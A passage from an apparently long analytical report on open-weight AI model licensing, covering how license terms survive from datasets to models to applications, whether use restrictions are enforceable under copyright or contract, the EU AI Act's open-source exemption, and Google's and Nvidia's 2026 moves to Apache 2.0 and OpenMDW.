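Such weighting can be large. The text-matching model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 lists 21 datasets, and 1,656 applications use it. If every combination of dataset and application passed the researchers' filters, this model accounts for 34,776 chains, or 15% of the total.

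The choice of applications may matter too. The 2026 study follows a method similar to that of the group's February 2026 audit, which left out GitHub projects without stars. The owners of such projects probably pay less attention to licenses.

Neither figure is a good estimate of how often AI-specific terms survive in general, but both are low enough to support the main finding that these labels almost never appear on applications.

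### Permissive labels without license texts

The 95.1% survival rate for permissive licenses doesn't measure whether people kept the license text and copyright notice, as those licenses require.

The February audit, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, tested this on 28,724 chains in which the dataset, the model and the application all had an MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD label. The researchers scanned the files of each one for the full license text and for a notice naming the copyright holder:

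| | Number | Has the license text | Has the text and a copyright notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 74.2% |

Large organizations did no better than individuals. Among 462 datasets and models from 15 of the most followed organizations on Hugging Face, seven had both parts.

The difference between models and applications probably comes from the websites that host them. A GitHub project conventionally has a separate license file. On Hugging Face, uploaders enter the license in a field at the top of the model card, and most never add the license text. Programmers who use a model without a notice have nothing to preserve.

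The researchers then checked 2,104 links to applications from the few models with both parts. Only 5.75% of the applications kept the model's copyright notice. The test looked for the exact wording, so it missed rephrased notices, and few models qualified for it. Still, the main condition of permissive licenses survived about as rarely as AI-specific labels did in the July study, while the license name, "MIT" or "Apache", lasts along the chain.

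Jewitt and colleagues argue that reuse without the notices may fall outside the license, which would leave the user without permission. This seems unlikely to cause much trouble when the owner chose the license label, because an owner who announced that a model was under the MIT license would have difficulty suing people who believed it. The danger is greater when the uploader had no right to license the material. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under an MIT label until a Danish rights group forced its withdrawal in 2023.

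### One model through the chain: StarCoder

BigCode, an open research project, developed StarCoder, a model that writes computer code. The model was trained on permissively licensed data and released under a restrictive license, and applications built on it then carried permissive labels. According to the *BigCode Governance Card* (2023), a team at the software company ServiceNow spent several months building the dataset, called The Stack, by collecting permissively licensed projects from GitHub and filtering out duplicates and very large files. The Turing Way's *bigcode casestudy* describes 6.4 terabytes of processed data, which people can download only after agreeing to terms of use.

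BigCode trained StarCoder, a model with 15.5 billion parameters, on code in more than 80 programming languages from The Stack, excluding code whose owners had opted out. It then added restrictions that the original code had not carried. The model's license bans 14 uses (ScanCode LicenseDB, *BigCode Open RAIL-M v1 License Agreement*). BigCode took most of these bans from BigScience's license and added one on making malware. Users must tick a box on Hugging Face agreeing to the "use restrictions and sharing requirements" to get the weights (BigCode, *StarCoder*).

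At least some people who build models on StarCoder keep these terms. TheBloke published *minotaur-15B-GGML*, a converted version of the StarCoder derivative Minotaur, with both the license label and the acceptance prompt.

The July study found 321 applications that use StarCoder and have a license label, and 314 of them had no AI-specific license. Jewitt and colleagues conclude that no record of the prohibitions remains for these applications.

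### Whether those applications broke the license

The StarCoder license does not cover source code. BigCode releases its own code for the model under Apache 2.0, so a permissive license on StarCoder software is entirely normal. The sharing requirements apply when somebody passes the model or a modified version to another person, which includes offering it as an online service. An application can use StarCoder in at least three ways:

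| How the application uses StarCoder | Whether its developer shares the model | What the license requires of the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Its code downloads the weights from Hugging Face to the user's computer | No | To obey the bans; the user accepts the license separately |
| The project includes the weights or a fine-tuned copy | Yes | To impose the bans on recipients and give them the license |
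| The developer runs it as an online service | Yes | The same, for example through the terms of service |

In all three cases, a developer could follow the license and still license the application's code under MIT. In the second case, the project would contain a license text that ScanCode might detect. In the third, the bans could be in terms of service on a company's website, which neither audit covered.

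The first case is probably the most common, because Jewitt and colleagues found applications by looking for code that loads a model by its Hugging Face name, and such code usually fetches the weights from there. The same problem probably inflated Wang and colleagues' count of conflicts on GitHub.

For comparison, Jewitt and colleagues report in their 2025 audit that 81.5% of projects that use closed models through a company's online service also have permissive licenses. Those licenses cover the projects' code and do not free users from the company's terms of service for the model.

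BigCode's own guidance gives the auditors some support. If a company fine-tunes StarCoder and builds it into a coding assistant, BigCode treats the whole assistant as a modified version of the model. In BigCode's view, the company must therefore pass the bans on to the assistant's users, although it may reword them to match its other contracts. But this guidance covers applications that contain a modified model, and the audits do not separate those from other applications.

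So the 314 missing labels and the 35.5% conflict rate are better evidence of whether users are told about restrictions than of how often anyone violates them, since a missing label or a license conflict isn't necessarily a violation. A programmer who installs an MIT-labeled tool built on StarCoder will still see the license prompt when the tool tries to download the weights, but a person who uses the tool through somebody's website won't. If a model has no prompt, even the programmer may never learn of its restrictions. In another of the July study's examples, a GitHub project uses the language model SOLAR, whose license forbids commercial use. The project has no license and doesn't warn users about the ban.

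Missing labels also don't show whether people use the models for banned purposes, which none of the studies checked. An application's users may follow or ignore the restrictions whether or not it keeps the label. A platform can also apply a restriction without relying on the label of the last model in the chain. Hugging Face removed models relating to Xi Jinping, China's leader, in 2022 and 2023. According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023), the staff justified removing one of them, a singing model, by citing a custom license on one of its components and the model's political use.

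All the application figures come from public GitHub projects written in Python, and mostly involve well-liked models. They leave out private software inside banks, hospitals and large companies, where licenses probably matter most. Jewitt and colleagues acknowledge that relying on declared training data biases the results in an unknown direction.

### Whether modules are to blame

None of the audits compares modular licenses with fixed ones. Their AI-specific category groups Meta's Llama licenses, which have a single text for each version, with the RAIL family, and nearly all the RAILs in use are also ready-made texts such as BigScience's.

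The July study's count would mostly miss licenses from the RAIL generator. The study left out 12.2% of its candidate chains because they contained license names that the researchers could not match to a known category. It also treated Hugging Face's "other" label as no license. A license with its own generated identifier probably ends up in one of those two groups.

Creative Commons licenses are the best substitute, since authors do assemble them from options. In the 2025 audit, 6.7% of applications kept a model's noncommercial license, compared with 0.4% for AI-specific licenses and 25.3% for copyleft ones. From dataset to model, noncommercial terms survived in 20.7% of cases and share-alike terms in 3.9%. The GPL and Llama licenses don't survive more often than the noncommercial ones at every step, as they would if modularity made terms disappear.

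Copyleft is especially telling because the GPL is one text with no options and has a steward, a long history and tools that detect it. Yet in the July study it survived from dataset to model in 0.9% of cases. AI-specific licenses had almost the opposite record. Both match how common each type already is at the destination, according to the 2025 audit:

| | AI-specific | Copyleft |
|---|---|---|
| Share of license labels on models | 19.0% | 0.6% |
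| Survival from dataset to model | 55.8% | 0.9% |
| Share of license labels on applications | 0.2% | 6.3% |
| Survival from model to application | 4.2% | 39.0% |

The shares and the survival rates come from different samples, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that people mostly choose the kind of license others around them use, and that a restriction survives where it is already customary. Model developers know RAILs and rarely use the GPL, while application programmers know the GPL and have hardly any experience with RAILs.

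Modular licenses have a labeling problem that better clauses won't solve. Laufer and colleagues counted 162 license types on Hugging Face, 98 of which the site offers as standard choices. A developer who selects Apache 2.0 gets a label that other people and their software recognize, but one who assembles a license from modules may have to select "other" and rely on the next person to open the license file.

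## Whether use restrictions bind, and what European law rewards

When an application drops the license label of the model inside it, the legal consequences depend on whether the model's developer relies on copyright or contract to enforce its restrictions. Copyright can bind people who never agreed to a contract, but it may not protect model weights.

### Copyright and contract

Suppose the medical lab publishes its model with the ban on using it to deny insurance coverage. A software company downloads the model and passes a copy to an insurer without mentioning the ban, and the insurer uses it to refuse claims.

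If the lab owns a copyright in the weights, nobody may copy them without its permission. The insurer has never seen the license, but it has no other permission either, so the lab can argue that the insurer's copy infringes its copyright. A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so if the lab has only a contract, it could sue the software company, which accepted the terms, but probably not the insurer.

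Copyright also gives the lab better remedies. A US court can order an infringer to stop and, if the owner registered the work in time, award damages without proof of loss. In a contract case the lab would usually have to prove its losses, and it loses nothing when an insurer refuses claims.

American courts also distinguish conditions, which limit the permission to copy, from covenants, which are promises by the user. A copyright owner can sue for infringement if the user breaks a condition, but has only a contract claim if the user breaks a covenant.

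The leading open source case, *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, concerned whether breaking a license's terms infringes copyright or only breaches a contract. Robert Jacobsen had released software for running model trains under the Artistic License, and he accused Matthew Katzer of using files from it without the required notices of authorship. eWeek reported that the trial court ruled in August 2007 that leaving out the notices only breached a contract, and refused to order Katzer to stop. The appeals court disagreed in 2008 and treated such terms as "enforceable copyright conditions". People who defend AI licenses often rely on this case because it showed that an owner who gives software away can still enforce the license terms.

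The case supports some clauses more than others. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), another appeals court considered the terms of the online game World of Warcraft, which forbade players to use bots, programs that play for them. It held that a player who used a bot broke the terms but did not infringe copyright, because the ban had no connection to the rights that copyright gives, such as copying and distribution. Otherwise, a software company could turn any conduct it disliked into infringement by banning it in its terms.

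A requirement to keep notices concerns copying, as does a flow-down clause. A ban on denying insurance coverage looks more like the ban on bots in *MDY*. An owner might get around this with a license that ends automatically when somebody breaks a ban, since any later copy would then lack permission, but the court's worry would apply to that too.

### Why weights may have no copyright

All of this assumes the lab has a copyright. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that it probably doesn't. Peter Henderson is a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley is a law professor at Stanford.

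Henderson and Lemley start from the rule that US copyright protects only human authorship. In 2023 the Copyright Office compared a prompt to the instructions a customer gives a commissioned artist. The user decides what the picture should show, but the machine determines how it is drawn, so the user isn't the author. Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning covers training, because researchers choose the data and the method, but an automatic process sets the model's billions of numbers.

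They also argue that weights are functional. American law denies copyright to procedures, systems and methods of operation, and weights are in effect the procedure by which a model turns input into output.

One argument for copyright in model weights is that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros of a finished program, although people can't easily read it. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, and weights are not. Another argument is that someone who downloads a model copies the whole file, whereas many of the cases about functional software involved people who copied only an interface and wrote the rest themselves.

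This step seems to me the least certain in their argument, and they say only that weights are "likely" unprotected.

Training a model involves many more decisions than writing a prompt. To make a model argue from one political viewpoint, for example, researchers collect suitable data and adjust the weights until the model does so. A judge could find enough authorship in those choices.

Henderson and Lemley also doubt that a developer could claim copyright in its selection of training data. The United States has no separate right in databases, so the selection must be creative, and scraping everything one can from the internet isn't. Most developers also don't own the underlying texts. The objection about creativity is weaker in the EU, which has a database right that protects investment and doesn't require creativity.

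In theory, a developer could train a model to memorize some of the developer's own writing and then claim that the weights contain a copy of it. No company is likely to try this, because it would help the authors and publishers who are suing AI companies by arguing that weights contain copies of their work. According to The Decoder, a Munich court that ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics and the UK High Court in Getty Images' case took opposite views of whether weights contain copies of the works they were trained on. Those rulings concern other people's rights in the weights and don't settle whether the developer has any.

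If Henderson and Lemley are right, a permissive license loses little, because people may do roughly what it allows with the weights even without a license. Copyleft and use restrictions lose much more, since both depend on the owner's power to refuse permission.

### What contract law can still do

Without copyright, a developer has to rely mainly on contract, and Henderson and Lemley see three problems there:

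- Federal copyright law overrides some state contract law. Courts in some parts of the US won't enforce a contract term that forbids people to copy something copyright leaves free.
- Many users never made a contract with the developer. Someone can post a model's output online, and a stranger who trains on it has agreed to nothing.
- Courts may refuse to enforce terms that restrict competition, such as bans on training rival models, under antitrust law or the doctrine of copyright misuse.

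They expect bans on competition to do worse in court than bans on harmful uses. The first problem also matters less for a ban on using a model to deny insurance coverage, which restricts how a company uses the model rather than whether it may copy it. So a use restriction is probably safer as a contract term than as a copyright condition. A flow-down clause has the opposite problem, because it regulates copying, and these courts are most suspicious of contracts that do that.

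The second problem depends partly on how a developer releases the model. A user who ticks a box to get StarCoder's weights has clearly agreed to something, but a user who downloads a model with a license name at the top of its page may not have. The audits of Hugging Face and GitHub matter more here than they would under copyright, because a person who receives a model without its terms is usually not bound by them.

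Henderson and Lemley also considered laws against breaking digital locks and against unauthorized access to computers, but they don't expect either to help much. Someone who downloads a public file has not clearly broken a lock or accessed a computer without authorization.

Companies do bring contract suits over AI when they have signed an agreement. Proskauer's *Data license restrictions in the AI spotlight* (2025) describes a suit by Fastcase, a legal research company, against Alexi, which had licensed its data. Fastcase argued that the license didn't allow Alexi to use the data for a generative AI product, and Alexi replied that the agreement was never meant to prevent this. Fastcase ended the license and sued for breach of contract and other claims. Nobody in that dispute doubts that a contract exists, whereas the developer of an open-weight model may be unable to show that one does.

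Open source programmers had less success in their suit over AI tools that write code. A judge dismissed their claims under a copyright statute but let their claims for breach of open source licenses proceed, according to National Law Review's *Court Rules in Landmark AI Code Generator Case*. In September 2026 an appeals court upheld a dismissal in the programmers' case against OpenAI and Microsoft. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reports that the judges ruled on pleading grounds, because the programmers hadn't given enough notice of their theory about AI inputs. The ruling therefore gives little guidance on whether license terms bind AI developers.

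### Whether anyone has enforced a ban

As of late 2026, no court appears to have enforced a use restriction on a model. In December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had even sued over one.

They point out that developers had good test cases. Stable Diffusion's license forbids harassing people, and many people have used the model to make sexual images of others without consent, yet no developer took them to court. In August 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of websites that offered such images, but under California's law on unfair business practices rather than any license.

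The lack of lawsuits is only weak evidence that the terms are unenforceable, because a developer who wins such a case gains almost nothing and the people it would sue are often anonymous or poor. Henderson and Lemley reply that the companies involved can afford lawyers and that some lawyers would take the worst cases for free. Even so, a company might understandably leave the matter to prosecutors.

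Companies can also enforce terms without going to court. OpenAI banned the developer of a chatbot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips, which it could do because the developer needed an account. For open weights, the nearest equivalent is a request to a hosting site. In March 2023 Meta sent copyright takedown notices to sites that carried unofficial copies of its first Llama model, but it gave up as copies spread and some recipients contested the notices. Such notices rely on a claim to copyright in the weights, but a host can remove a model under its own rules without that claim, as Hugging Face did with the singing model.

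Company lawyers are probably the most important enforcers of use restrictions. Even when it is unclear whether a ban is enforceable, a cautious lawyer has to consider that a judge might uphold it, so the company can't simply ignore it. The Apache Software Foundation, for example, has been reviewing the terms of AI tools to see whether they restrict generated output in ways that conflict with the Open Source Definition. Its *Generative tooling terms reviewed*, still a draft, shows how much care an organization may take over terms that nobody has tested in court.

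The same caution has drawbacks. Henderson and Lemley describe how an image company's threatening terms worried researchers who were studying whether its model reproduced copyrighted material, until the company removed the wording. Bans that may not be enforceable tend to deter people who mean well, which is one of the reasons Henderson and Lemley want legislatures, not companies, to decide which uses of AI are unacceptable. Panelists whose discussion the OECD published in *Open source and open access licensing* raised the same possibility but did not settle it.

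### What the EU exemption is worth

The EU has legislated on AI, and its AI Act also treats some licenses better than others. The Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, meaning roughly models that can do many kinds of task. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts if its developer used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic calculations) to train it and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A provider must do the following, unless it qualifies for the exemption for free and open-source models:

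| Duty | With the exemption |
|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Lifted |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Lifted |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Lifted |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Remains |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Remains |

The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate others. Whatever license they choose, providers of these models must meet every duty in the table and also test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. A provider can argue that its model doesn't belong in this group, but the duties apply if the Commission disagrees.

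The license therefore makes a difference mainly for models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations. Most people who publish fine-tuned versions are also unaffected, because the Commission treats them as providers only if they use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. The medical lab would never use that much to fine-tune a model on its discharge notes.

Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, objects to rewarding openness, arguing that open-source models can make unlawful conduct easier and that developers use talk of "democratization" to avoid regulation.

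### How the Commission treats license terms

The Act itself contains no definition of open source AI, as the French data protection authority noted in CNIL's *In depth analysis open source practices in artificial intelligence* (2024). It does require a license that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission (2025) worked out what this means for particular terms:

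| License term | Effect on the exemption |
|---|---|
| Credit the developer | Allowed |
| Share modified versions under the same or comparable terms | Allowed |
| Noncommercial or research use only | Disqualifies |
| No redistribution | Disqualifies |
| Extra license above a number of monthly users | Disqualifies |
| Separate commercial license for particular uses | Disqualifies |
| Bans on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights | Allowed if proportionate, objective and nondiscriminatory |

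Licenses with commercial-threshold clauses clearly don't qualify for the exemption. Meta's Llama licenses, for example, require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request a separate license. A developer can't avoid the problem by charging in some other way, because the exemption also requires the model to be free of charge. The Commission counts it as charging if a provider offers the model only on its own website with advertisements, or collects users' personal data for anything except security. Optional paid support doesn't count as charging.

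Use restrictions are harder to judge. One paragraph of the guidelines allows no restrictions on using the model except attribution and share-alike. A later paragraph lets developers add "specific, safety-oriented terms". The second is presumably an exception to the first, but the Commission doesn't list acceptable bans, so each one has to pass a proportionality test.

Some bans would probably be compatible with the exemption, and others would not. A ban on weapons protects public safety. The RAIL generator's optional ban on academic dishonesty does not, so a developer who selected it could lose the exemption. Llama 2's ban on using it to improve other models protects Meta's business. The Hippocratic License's military module bars armies from using the software for any purpose, so it targets a category of user. The medical lab's ban on denying insurance coverage might be allowed as a protection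 of fundamental rights, but it would be safer if it applied to anyone who used the model to deny people care, not only to insurers.

The more bans a license contains, the more likely it is that at least one will not be upheld. Suppose a lawyer thinks each of BLOOM's 13 bans has an independent 95% chance of being upheld. The chance that all 13 are upheld is then 0.95¹³, or about 51%. BLOOM's blanket ban on medical advice looks less likely to be upheld than the 95% assumed here.

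Oddly, the exemption also means that only developers whose licenses fail the test have a legal duty to tell companies building on their models about use restrictions. The documentation they must give those companies includes the acceptable use policy. Exempt developers must still publish basic information on how their models can be used.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

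The Commission has not made licenses a priority. The first test of its new powers concerned incidents at AI labs, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In late November it was still questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). It does not appear to have issued new guidance on open source licenses since August, so the July 2025 text is still the best guide to which bans are acceptable.

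### The French preference for ethical restrictions

PEReN, the French government's center of expertise on digital platforms, runs a tool for comparing generative models. According to McDuff and colleagues, PEReN prefers very open models with a "license which does not allow unethical usage".

A participant in *The Open Source AI Definition used in the wild*, a thread on OSI's forum, found that PEReN's tool uses the criteria from OSI's definition of open source AI, which no license with use restrictions can meet. So a developer who follows PEReN's preference can't meet all of the tool's criteria. The thread also shows how easily people misread custom terms, since PEReN had to correct its entries on the licenses for Llama 3.1 and 3.2. The Llama 3.2 license bars Europeans from using some of the models.

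PEReN's preference has no legal force, and a government comparison page probably influences few developers. The preference is partly compatible with the Commission's guidelines, since a license with a few narrow bans on dangerous uses could satisfy both. But "unethical" covers more than public safety, so a developer who banned everything PEReN might consider unethical would risk losing the exemption.

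### One text or many

For a developer of a medium-sized model, the safest way to get the exemption is to use a permissive license. MIT and Apache 2.0 certainly qualify, with no need to argue that use restrictions are proportionate. The exemption saves only a modest amount of work, because the developer must still provide a copyright policy and a training summary. A company that expects to earn license fees from large customers will probably forgo the exemption and do the extra paperwork.

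The Act encourages developers of medium-sized models to use common license texts, but it gives developers of the most capable models no reason to do so, because models with systemic risk get no exemption under any license. The companies that wrote new conditions for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 in 2026 therefore probably lost no exemption by doing so.

Doubt about copyright encourages custom terms, because a company that can't count on copyright needs a proper contract, with a clear act of acceptance, a choice of law and a usable remedy. Each company's lawyers will draft one to suit their own client. Courts also haven't ruled on any of the restrictive licenses, so none has the learning benefits that Kahan and Klausner describe. If a judge upheld the bans in one license, other developers would have a good reason to copy its wording, but for now they have no legal record on which to prefer one license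 over another.

Compliance departments push the other way, toward the permissive texts they already know.

California requires a particular clause in many companies' licenses without imposing a common license. As Henderson and Lemley explain, its AI Transparency Act requires covered providers to put hidden labels in generated content and to bind their licensees by contract to keep the labeling feature working. A provider that learns of a breach must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. Companies can write the clause in their own words. The duty to stop comes from the statute, so it doesn't depend on copyright in the weights.

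## Gemma 4 and OpenMDW: giving up custom terms

Google and Nvidia had both published open-weight models under their own licenses, but in 2026 they moved new releases to permissive ones. Google chose Apache 2.0, and Nvidia chose OpenMDW, which was written for AI models by the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports many open source projects.

### What the Gemma terms required

Gemma is Google's family of open-weight models, built with the same research as its closed Gemini models. Anyone who uses or copies a model older than Gemma 4 accepts Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*. These terms forbid breaking the law and refer users to a separate list of banned uses, Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*, which includes spam, malware, harassment, sexually explicit content, tracking people without their consent and practicing medicine without a license.

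One entry is close to the medical lab's insurance ban, since it covers automated decisions in areas such as healthcare, housing and insurance. But Google put it in a list of content "intended to misinform, misrepresent or mislead", so it isn't clear whether an insurer that openly uses a machine to refuse claims would break the rule.

Google can also update the policy "from time to time". A RAIL lists its bans in the license text, so a developer knows at download what is forbidden. Under the Gemma terms, the bans are whatever Google's web page currently lists. Suppose the lab fine-tunes Gemma 3, sells it to hospitals, and Google then bans the processing of patient records. If the lab copied the old list into its contracts, those contracts are now out of date. If it linked to Google's page instead, the hospitals have agreed to a document that neither they nor the lab controls. A court might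 refuse to hold earlier users to a new list, but the lab's lawyer can't count on that.

Anyone who shares a Gemma model or a derivative has to do four things:

- make the use restrictions "an enforceable provision" of any agreement that governs the model, and tell recipients about them;
- give recipients a copy of the terms;
- mark the files they changed;
- include a notice file that names the terms, unless they offer the model only as an online service.

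The wording of the first duty closely follows BLOOM's license, so Google reused RAIL's flow-down clause in a document it wrote itself. Like BLOOM's license, the Gemma terms count a hosted service as distribution and let developers add terms that don't conflict with the original ones.

The terms also apply to some models that contain none of Gemma's weights. Google claims no rights in the text Gemma generates, and that text is not a derivative, but a model trained on it "to perform similarly to Gemma" is. If the lab has Gemma 3 write 50,000 sample summaries and trains a small model to imitate them, the small model probably comes with all four duties. If the lab uses the same summaries to train a program that only sorts notes by language, the program probably doesn't, because it wouldn't perform similarly to Gemma. Meta's early Llama licenses banned training other models on Llama's output,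 whereas Google allowed it but applied its terms to models trained to perform like Gemma.

Google may end the agreement if a user breaks any term, and the user must then delete every copy of Gemma and its derivatives. The terms give users no time to fix a breach, whereas the Hippocratic License gives them 30 days. Google also reserved the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise" if it reasonably believed someone was breaking the terms. It's hard to see how Google could do that to a file on the lab's own server, but a hospital's lawyer would still ask about it.

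### Google's move to Apache 2.0

Google released Gemma 4 in four sizes on 2 April 2026 under Apache 2.0. Google explained in its launch announcement, *Gemma 4*, "You gave us feedback, and we listened." Slashdot's *Google Announces Gemma 4 Open AI Models, Switches To Apache 2.0 License* quotes Ars Technica's report that Google acknowledged developers' frustration with its licensing.

Google's *Gemma 4* (2026), a post on the company's open source blog, gives three reasons for moving to the Apache license: autonomy, control and clarity. Autonomy means that people may change the models and build on them. Control means that they can run the models privately on their own machines. They could already do this with earlier versions, but the clause on remote restriction no longer applies. Clarity is the most informative reason. Google wanted developers to build without having "to navigate prescriptive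 terms of service", and it described Apache's terms as well understood. This is Kahan and Klausner's argument about learning benefits, and Google makes it despite having enough lawyers to write its own license.

The change probably also makes it easier to qualify for the EU's exemption for open models, since a ban on sexually explicit content is hard to defend as a specific safety measure. Neither post mentions the exemption.

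Gemma was widely used even under its old, restrictive terms. By April 2026 developers had downloaded Gemma models over 400 million times and made more than 100,000 variants, nearly all of them from versions released under those terms. But developers who dropped the terms had mostly switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT, and Google ended up making the same switch.

Neither post mentions the prohibited use policy or explains why the bans were necessary in 2024 but not in 2026. The policy still applies to the older models and to anything people build from them, so the lab's version of Gemma 3 remains restricted. The lab would have to start again from Gemma 4 to be free of the bans.

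Bans on certain uses also still apply to Gemma 4 when Google runs it. On Google's developer forum, a reply to Dawid_M's question in *GEMMA API. Important question* explained that people who use the model through Google's online service must follow its terms and a prohibited use policy, and contrasted this with downloading the weights. The restrictions therefore remain where Google can enforce them by closing an account.

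Google has also kept custom terms for some specialized models. Health AI Developer Foundations, its collection of models for medical use, has separate terms and its own list of prohibited uses. The *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* gives Google the same right to update that list.

### One license for a whole release

Apache 2.0 dates from 2004 and was written for software. A model release usually contains weights, code, documentation and sometimes data, and different rights may protect different parts, such as copyright for the code and the EU's database right for the data. According to Hugging Face's *Why We Built the OpenMDW License*, the Linux Foundation developed OpenMDW (the Open Model, Data & Weights License Agreement) for such releases, working with Amazon, Meta, IBM, Microsoft and others in 2025.

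Dolan (2026), in *For Approval*, submitted version 1.1 to OSI on the Linux Foundation's behalf and compared it with the older licenses. The main differences from Apache 2.0 are these:

| | Apache 2.0 | OpenMDW 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Not named | Named |
| Data | Not named; no explicit grant of database rights | Named, with database rights |
| Documentation | Named | Named |
| Generated output | Not mentioned | No restrictions |
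| Duties when sharing | Keep the license and notices, pass on any NOTICE file, mark changed files | Keep the license and notices |
| Lawsuits that end the user's rights | A patent suit ends the patent license | A patent or copyright suit ends all rights |

OpenMDW lets people "deal in the Model Materials without restriction" under any copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights in them. The grant works whether or not a court decides that copyright protects model weights, because it covers any right that turns out to exist.

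How much this adds is debatable. If Henderson and Lemley are right about copyright in weights, a gap in Apache's grant does little harm in the United States. Fontana, the Red Hat lawyer, considers Apache 2.0 a good license for model weights, according to TechTarget. The sentence on output may be more useful, since companies that sell access to models often restrict what customers do with the text, and users have learned to check for such restrictions.

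The license covers only what a developer chooses to release. If the medical lab published its weights and code under OpenMDW, it would not have to publish the discharge notes it trained on. The license also does not remove other people's rights, which users have to clear themselves, so a model with a noncommercial dataset in its history is no safer legally under OpenMDW than under MIT.

OpenMDW has no modules because its first audience, academic researchers, had trouble choosing licenses. They wanted to follow the Model Openness Framework, which grades how complete a model release is, but many didn't know which license to use for each part of a release. They told the Linux Foundation that they wanted one license for everything. A developer can add the OpenMDW file to a repository without answering any questions, and every copy of a given version has the same terms, so a reader only has to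 learn them once. A developer who wants even one ban has to use a different license, as the Linux Foundation intended. Dolan describes OpenMDW as having "no use restrictions, no output restrictions, and notice-only conditions".

### The clause about lawsuits

The Linux Foundation (2026) released version 1.1 of OpenMDW on 28 May 2026. Under version 1.0, a user who sued anyone over patents in the model lost the license. The only substantive change in version 1.1 was to extend this rule to copyright suits. The license has no upgrade clause, so a model released under version 1.0 stays under that version until its owner relicenses it.

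Corporate lawyers had asked for the change because a company that trains on large amounts of other people's writing has more to fear from copyright suits than from patent suits. Dolan told OSI's reviewers that the clause was modeled on Nvidia's license. So Nvidia, the largest adopter of the steward's license, influenced the standard text, much as underwriters did with bonds.

If a novelist who uses an OpenMDW model sues its developer, claiming that the weights contain her books, she loses the right to use that model. Dolan argued that this is fair, because she would be claiming that the model is unlawful while relying on a license to use it. She could still seek every remedy, and she would keep the license if she sued only over a particular output or if the other side had sued her first.

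In *For Approval*, Duan, the researcher behind ModelGo, asked what would happen if 99% of the world's models carried the license. He wrote that someone in his position would have to stop asserting his copyright, give up AI, or hope that AI companies are kind. This overstates the effect somewhat, since a suit over one model doesn't end the license for unrelated ones. But an author whose work is in most training sets might have a claim against most developers, and the more models she wanted to keep using, the more she would lose by suing. Duan nevertheless thought approving one more open license would do no harm.

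Apache 2.0 and several other approved licenses have similar rules for patent suits, and some of them end the copyright license too. A participant in *For Approval* found an approved license, OCLC-2.0, whose rule covers any claim of intellectual property infringement. Dolan argued on 24 August that the Open Source Definition doesn't address such triggers, and Fontana (2026) was still disputing the matter in *For Approval* the next day. The clause may also cause trouble for anyone combining OpenMDW code with GPLv2 code, since the Free Software Foundation objected to Apache's narrower clause.

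Dolan told the reviewers that he knew of no other AI model license submitted to OSI, but Duan had submitted his 18 months earlier. Both men were trying to fill much the same gap with short permissive licenses for models, and the Linux Foundation apparently hadn't noticed.

### Nvidia and the steward's census

Nvidia had at least three licenses for its open models. The *Open Model License Agreement*, last modified in October 2025, allowed commercial use but ended automatically if a user disabled a safety guardrail without adding a similar one suited to the use. It also required users to follow Nvidia's separate ethics terms. Nvidia could update the license to comply with new laws, and users then had to accept the new version or stop using the model. The similarly named Nvidia *Open Model Agreement* had conditions much like Apache's. A third license covered the Nemotron language models.

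On 28 May Nvidia announced that it would use OpenMDW 1.1 for future releases in four families: Nemotron, Cosmos (simulation), Isaac GR00T (robotics) and Ising (quantum computing). Older models kept their existing terms. In August, the license table on Nvidia's open source site listed Nemotron 3 and Cosmos 3 under OpenMDW and Isaac GR00T still under the older custom license and Apache 2.0.

*OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026), a Linux Foundation count of adopters dated 31 August, found 48 release groups from 12 publishers, and 30 of the groups were Nvidia's. Foundation staff searched model hubs, license files and announcements, and counted a release only if they could tie its weights to OpenMDW. They left out mirrors, other people's compressed copies, and older Nvidia models. They also compared license files with labels and found a mismatch for at least one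 model, OpenSeek-Small-v1 from the Chinese research institute BAAI.

This method is careful and stricter than counting labels on Hugging Face. But the steward has an interest in showing growth, and it counted only its own license, so we can't tell from the census what share of new models use it. Adoption is also concentrated. Nvidia accounts for 62.5% of the groups, so the effective number of publishers is between 2.4 and 2.5, however the other 18 groups are divided among the other 11 publishers.

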